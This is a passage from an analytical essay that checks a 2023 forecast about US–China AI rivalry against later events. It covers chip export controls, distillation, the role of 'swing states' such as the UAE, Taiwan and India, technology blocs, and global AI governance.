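Washington moved to close that gap almost three years later, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a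 data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been at almost three times the limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites that work as one system, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

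Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned operations, and formally repeals most of the Biden framework. The cloud forecast has proved correct, but it deserves limited credit because Cohen and Lee called such rules only "possible".

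Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's expectation for a worst case, a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI is also late with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source partly blames the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have built against distillation. The new rule may push the release into 2027, but it is very unlikely to have caused the original delay.

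### Do the controls work?

Cohen and Lee thought export controls would matter less if making models bigger stopped bringing worthwhile gains, or if most AI work moved to inference that older chips could handle. The first has not happened. The second has happened only in part, since inference has grown but runs best on the newest chips, so the forecast remains unresolved. V4's use of Huawei processors gives the forecast some support because it suggests that a Chinese company can run a strong model without the best American hardware. However, running a model on those chips is still much easier than training a frontier model on them.

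The case against the controls rests mainly on how good Chinese models have become. K3 led some observers to doubt that the controls were working. But Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to people who spoke to The Information, whose report Tom's Hardware summarised. Moonshot reportedly used chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot's engineers had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. If this account is right, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement and of how badly Chinese labs want the restricted chips.

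Other evidence suggests that the shortage hurts. In February 2026, Moonshot said publicly that it was acutely short of computing resources and appealed for more suppliers, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026). It was also exploring how to adapt its systems to Chinese chips.

The main long-term objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own industry. Part of the case for selling H200s to China was that its firms would stay dependent on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the sales helped Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push for self-reliance. If Beijing will pursue its own chips either way, selling it better American ones will do little to keep its firms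 dependent. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment still trail foreign leaders in most of the categories needed for advanced chips, so self-reliance at the frontier remains some way off.

Distillation is a harder problem for the policy because it requires access to a model, not a chip. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models but argues that the practice is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cohen and Lee discussed distillation only as a way to make models cheaper, and missed that a rival could use it to catch up.

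The controls seem to have raised Chinese labs' costs and probably slowed them, without keeping them far from the frontier. Cohen and Lee were right that the controls would become more important. They were less clear about how much a country could achieve while short of chips. So far China has achieved a great deal, at least while it can rent hardware abroad and learn from its rivals' models. In November 2026, Washington and the American labs put heavy pressure on both routes at once for the first time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* may prove right about the consequences, but a few weeks of evidence isn't enough to tell.

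### Two ecosystems?

Cohen and Lee thought AI "could accelerate the fragmentation between the US and Chinese technology ecosystems". Policy has moved in that direction. Washington restricts what American firms may sell, Beijing restricts what Chinese firms may import, and American labs try to keep Chinese developers from learning from their models.

The two countries' AI industries remain entangled. A leading Chinese model was reportedly trained on American chips, and American companies that want a cheaper alternative can use its published weights. According to The Executive Brief, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Fable 5 is the stronger model, but many jobs don't need it. The split that the paper forecast has partly happened, and it has gone further in hardware than in software.

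The forecast that US–China research collaboration would slow is harder to judge. Vashistha cites a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Three-quarters of them worked for employers in the US or China. That confirms the two countries' dominance, but it doesn't show whether collaboration has slowed, because the study counted where researchers work and not whom they write papers with.

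Cohen has since become more sceptical of treating the rivalry as a race. He returned to the subject in TIME on 18 February 2026, a month after the H200 rule and soon after both governments had relaxed some controls. In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, he argues that asking whether the US or China will win "may simplify more than it clarifies". He asks what AI leadership means, what the countries are racing towards, and which supply chains are too connected to separate.

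A weakness of the 2023 essay is that it measured leadership mostly by who had the most advanced models and chips. The US is still ahead on that measure. But a country can also gain influence by supplying the models that other people download and adapt, and China leads in that.

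## Did the swing states gain influence and form blocs?

Most of the eight swing states matter more to the AI industry than they did in 2023. Most have also joined a bloc, but Washington set it up and leads it. It is much harder to find cases where they changed what either superpower did. Cohen and Lee wrote that many of these countries "have the power to meaningfully shape the future of AI". That could mean that they have something others need, or that they can use it as leverage. A country with a chip factory, for example, may be unable to use it as leverage because withholding the chips would hurt the country more than the other side.

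### The UAE as partner and arena

Cohen and Lee expected the UAE to be "a critical partner and arena of competition for the US and China", and in 2023 it was both. G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the state's AI plans, bought American chips, used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese technology firms. Washington pressed it to choose between the two countries. G42 sold the Chinese stakes and agreed to remove the Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

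A much larger deal followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary arrangement for the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. OpenAI and its partners took on the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE after OpenAI's US data-centre programme.

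In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to stop the chips from reaching third parties, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Washington also kept control of the licences. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s until November 2025, and it attached security and reporting requirements. That amount was roughly a third of the yearly share that Reuters had described.

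Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House call this alignment "from a position of strength", and few other countries could have got such terms. But aligning is not the same as swinging between powers, and the UAE's choice will be hard to reverse because a campus full of American chips needs American replacements. The UAE still has some freedom in software. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The forecast that the UAE would be a critical partner has proved right for the United States, but the forecast that it would be an "arena" has proved only partly right, because the contest over hardware ended early.

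Cohen was calling such arrangements "data center diplomacy" six months before the Abu Dhabi deal. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles in November 2024, he argued that data centres were becoming a bottleneck and that the US would need "some sort of overflow option to meet demand". Swing states with money and energy could host the overflow.

The UAE deal closely matches this prediction, and Cohen deserves credit for it. But foreign sites are only a supplement, since most new computing power still goes to the United States. Hosting also gives a government limited leverage. Abu Dhabi could in principle cut the power to an American company's servers, but it would then lose its supply of chips and probably its reputation as a safe place to build.

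### Can the chip countries refuse?

Cohen and Lee also expected the importance of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to "continue to grow". It has, because the AI boom depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. A harder test of their influence is whether any of them can refuse the US government something it wants.

Taiwan has gained some influence. Its chips seem to have helped it get better terms from the United States, though it still had to promise large sums. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed making half of the chips America needs from Taiwan in the US, and Taiwan's government publicly rejected the idea. Under a trade agreement reached in January 2026, however, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the US, and the government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return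 Taiwan got lower tariffs and favourable treatment for chipmakers that build in America. Japan had promised $550 billion of investment in 2025, and South Korea $350 billion.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) helps explain why. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, optics and high-bandwidth memory that American companies can't do without, but they also depend on American processors, models and cloud services. If they tried to exploit their position, Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, threaten semiconductor tariffs or bring up its security commitments. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are especially vulnerable to the last of these because they rely on the United States for their defence. Brookings therefore advises against treating these supply positions as "instruments of pressure".

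China won concessions in 2025 by restricting rare earths. It controlled the supply directly, did not need American protection, and was prepared to accept the harm from a confrontation. None of the four chip countries meets all three conditions.

South Korea, which the essay described only as a chip country, has done more than any other swing state to add a second strength, in its case developing AI models. Its government reports that Korean developers produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models trail the best American and Chinese systems.

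### The EU, the UK, Israel and India

The essay included the EU because of its AI Act, parts of which Cohen and Lee thought other jurisdictions might adopt. Some have done so. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does for high-risk ones. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no penalties.

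Meanwhile the EU moved to delay part of its own law. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied a year later. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and early in 2026 both Parliament and the member governments backed new dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The forecast of regulatory influence has partly held up, since other countries borrowed the Act's structure even while the EU was reconsidering its timing.

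The essay's judgement that the EU would lead in regulation and lag in innovation still looks right. In February 2025 the EU announced a goal of €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The tender that opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven of them, in the hope of attracting at least €20 billion from private investors. None will operate before about mid-2028. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings criticises regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

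In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain has no general AI law, so by that standard the ambition failed. It does have the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and was testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release by late 2024. The testing gives the British government knowledge that most governments lack, but it depends largely on the companies' cooperation. Aspen Digital describes the UK as a constrained middle power that keeps "immense convening power" and attracts talent but may struggle to retain it. The summits have since moved to Paris and New Delhi and dropped "safety" from their names, and the UK declined to sign the final statement in Paris.

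Cohen and Lee expected AI to transform cyber security and defence "to Israel's advantage". Israeli cyber security has done well commercially. In March 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud-security company founded by Israelis, for $32 billion. But although Israel had plenty of AI talent, its military still ran part of its work on a foreign company's computers, under that company's terms, a dependence the essay did not address. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

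India, Cohen's main example in 2023, is the best test of multi-alignment. In August 2025 the Trump administration put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, which brought the total to 50%. It lifted the extra tariff in February 2026, saying that India had committed to stop the purchases. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology bloc.

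India has had more success as a market. Google pledged $15 billion for an AI hub there in late 2025, and Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion. India also benefited when Washington dropped the Biden-era framework for chip exports. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) lists India, Singapore and Malaysia among the countries that would have faced caps on American chips. The Commerce Department said it abandoned the framework partly because of the harm to relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. This may be the clearest sign of collective influence in the period, though the countries had not formed a bloc. American chipmakers also wanted the framework dropped, so it is hard to know how much the countries' objections counted.

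### Blocs, mostly around Washington

Swing states have entered several substantial AI partnerships since 2023, as the essay suggested they might.

The largest example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members sign a political declaration, which is weaker than a treaty. They pledge to reduce risky dependencies, protect sensitive technology and look for joint projects. Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel were among the first to sign, followed by the UAE in January 2026 and India in February. Six of the eight swing states had joined within about ten weeks. Taiwan and the Netherlands took part in the launch meeting but did not sign then.

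Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026. Its analysis also covers the EU's entry, a draft American letter on exclusivity and a rival body led by China. If Washington insists on exclusivity, membership will be hard to combine with the multi-alignment that made these countries swing states.

Partnerships without a superpower are rarer and smaller. In February 2025 France and the UAE agreed to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with an investment of €30 billion to €50 billion, but it would still need chips designed in America. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories. It is a national effort that Brookings would like other countries to join, and its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Blocs have formed as forecast, but so far the alliances among swing states are much weaker than those with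 the United States.

### Global rules

Cohen and Lee made three claims about AI governance, and two have held up well. They thought "meaningful and enforceable global norms" were out of reach in the short term, and three years later there are none. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, to be created within a year.

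"The Generative World Order" also described an AI version of the UN's climate science panel as realistic. The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. A separate group of scientists, commissioned after the Bletchley summit and led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, had already published its first full assessment of AI risks in January 2025. Both groups assess evidence but cannot make rules, much as the essay's model would suggest.

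The third claim was that like-minded groups, above all the G7's Hiroshima Process, would achieve more than efforts among countries with major differences. The Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct and a voluntary system, run by the OECD, for companies to report how they follow it. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more member countries than the EU, went further in September 2024 by opening a binding AI treaty for signature. The US, the UK and the EU all signed it, though parties need not apply it to national security.

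The premise that the United States and its allies would stay like-minded has weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed the final statement, while the United States and the UK refused. Six countries and ten companies joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. The forecast about like-minded groups has partly held up. These groups have produced more detailed commitments than the UN has, but almost none of those commitments bind a frontier developer.

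### Goldman's second list

Goldman Sachs returned to the idea in December 2026 with a report on "AI swing states". Press accounts credit the bank without naming a unit, so it would be unsafe to treat the report as Cohen and Lee's own revision. Zapponini (2026), in *Non solo Cina e Usa*, writes that the bank shared it exclusively with Axios, and lists 16 countries in four groups. All eight from 2023 are there:

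| What the group provides | On the 2023 list | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and industrial equipment | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Germany |
| Capital, energy and infrastructure | UAE | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia |
| Research and engineering talent | UK, Israel | France, Canada |
| Large markets | India | Brazil, Indonesia |

The newer list moves up Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which the 2023 essay treated as more distant prospects, and omits Norway. It also counts paying customers as an asset and no longer has a separate category for the power to regulate. These changes reflect an industry that has spent enormous sums and needs places to build and customers. All eight original swing states remain, but this is weaker support for the forecast than it seems because the list is now twice as long.

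The new report is also more cautious about what the assets are worth. According to CFi.CN's *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026), Goldman warns that economic leverage may not bring geopolitical autonomy. If funding for AI tightens, countries with sovereign wealth will gain bargaining power, but if demand disappoints, they may be left subsidising idle data centres. Countries with nothing to offer risk becoming "AI deserts". Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with 77% for high-income countries.

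### Dependence, firms and acting together

In June 2026, the US government showed its allies how dependent they were when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, the company's most advanced model, and Fable, the more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, treats the episode as an early sign of what could follow.

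In the Carnegie analysis, the value of a swing state's assets depends on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict access. A place in the supply chain is then worth most, because it is one of the few things that could make Washington hesitate.

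It isn't clear how near that world is. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, and even that lag could matter a great deal. If METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months applied to both groups, the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models could (2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2).

Gideon Rachman is the more pessimistic critic. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The June cut-off supports his view. By contrast, the research group Forethought argues that the United States needs countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to beat China, and that they should bargain for a share of the benefits while they are needed. This is probably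 the chip countries' strongest source of leverage, but it weakens if Washington doubts that they would ever refuse to help.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, thinks the debate is about the wrong actors. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told middle powers in January to get a seat "at the table", and Newman replies that private companies already have the seats. Her comparison of Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP proves little, because market value reflects all expected future profits while GDP measures one year's output. She is more persuasive when she describes companies doing the work of intelligence agencies, as Anthropic did when it disrupted an Iranian plot to use its model against American warships. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also sees the leading labs as increasingly rivalling states in power.

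Newman's argument matters most for Taiwan and the Netherlands, each on Goldman's lists largely because of one company with its own shareholders and foreign customers. It works less well for the United States, where the companies may outrank many middle powers but the government can still give them orders. The Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and a few months later told it which countries it could serve.

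Brookings offers the most developed reply to the pessimists. It argues that no middle power can match the US or China alone, but a coalition could pool the expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where governments care who operates the system and under whose laws. It would aim to gain bargaining power at enough points that no country could be coerced through a single dependency.

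The obvious obstacle is money, since the plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years and the most plausible public instruments can supply only tens of billions. Europe's record is also mixed. Airbus succeeded with a balance sheet, binding orders and clear responsibility for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and diffuse governance, never produced a competitor to the large American providers.

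Public purchasing looks more promising. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money on offer for gigafactories. Governments control that spending directly, and redirecting some of it would be far less provocative than withholding chips or machines. However, trade rules limit how much they can favour local suppliers. In June 2026 the EU proposed a law that would let public bodies consider factors besides price when they buy cloud and AI services. It is still a proposal, and Brookings doubts the current draft would change many decisions.
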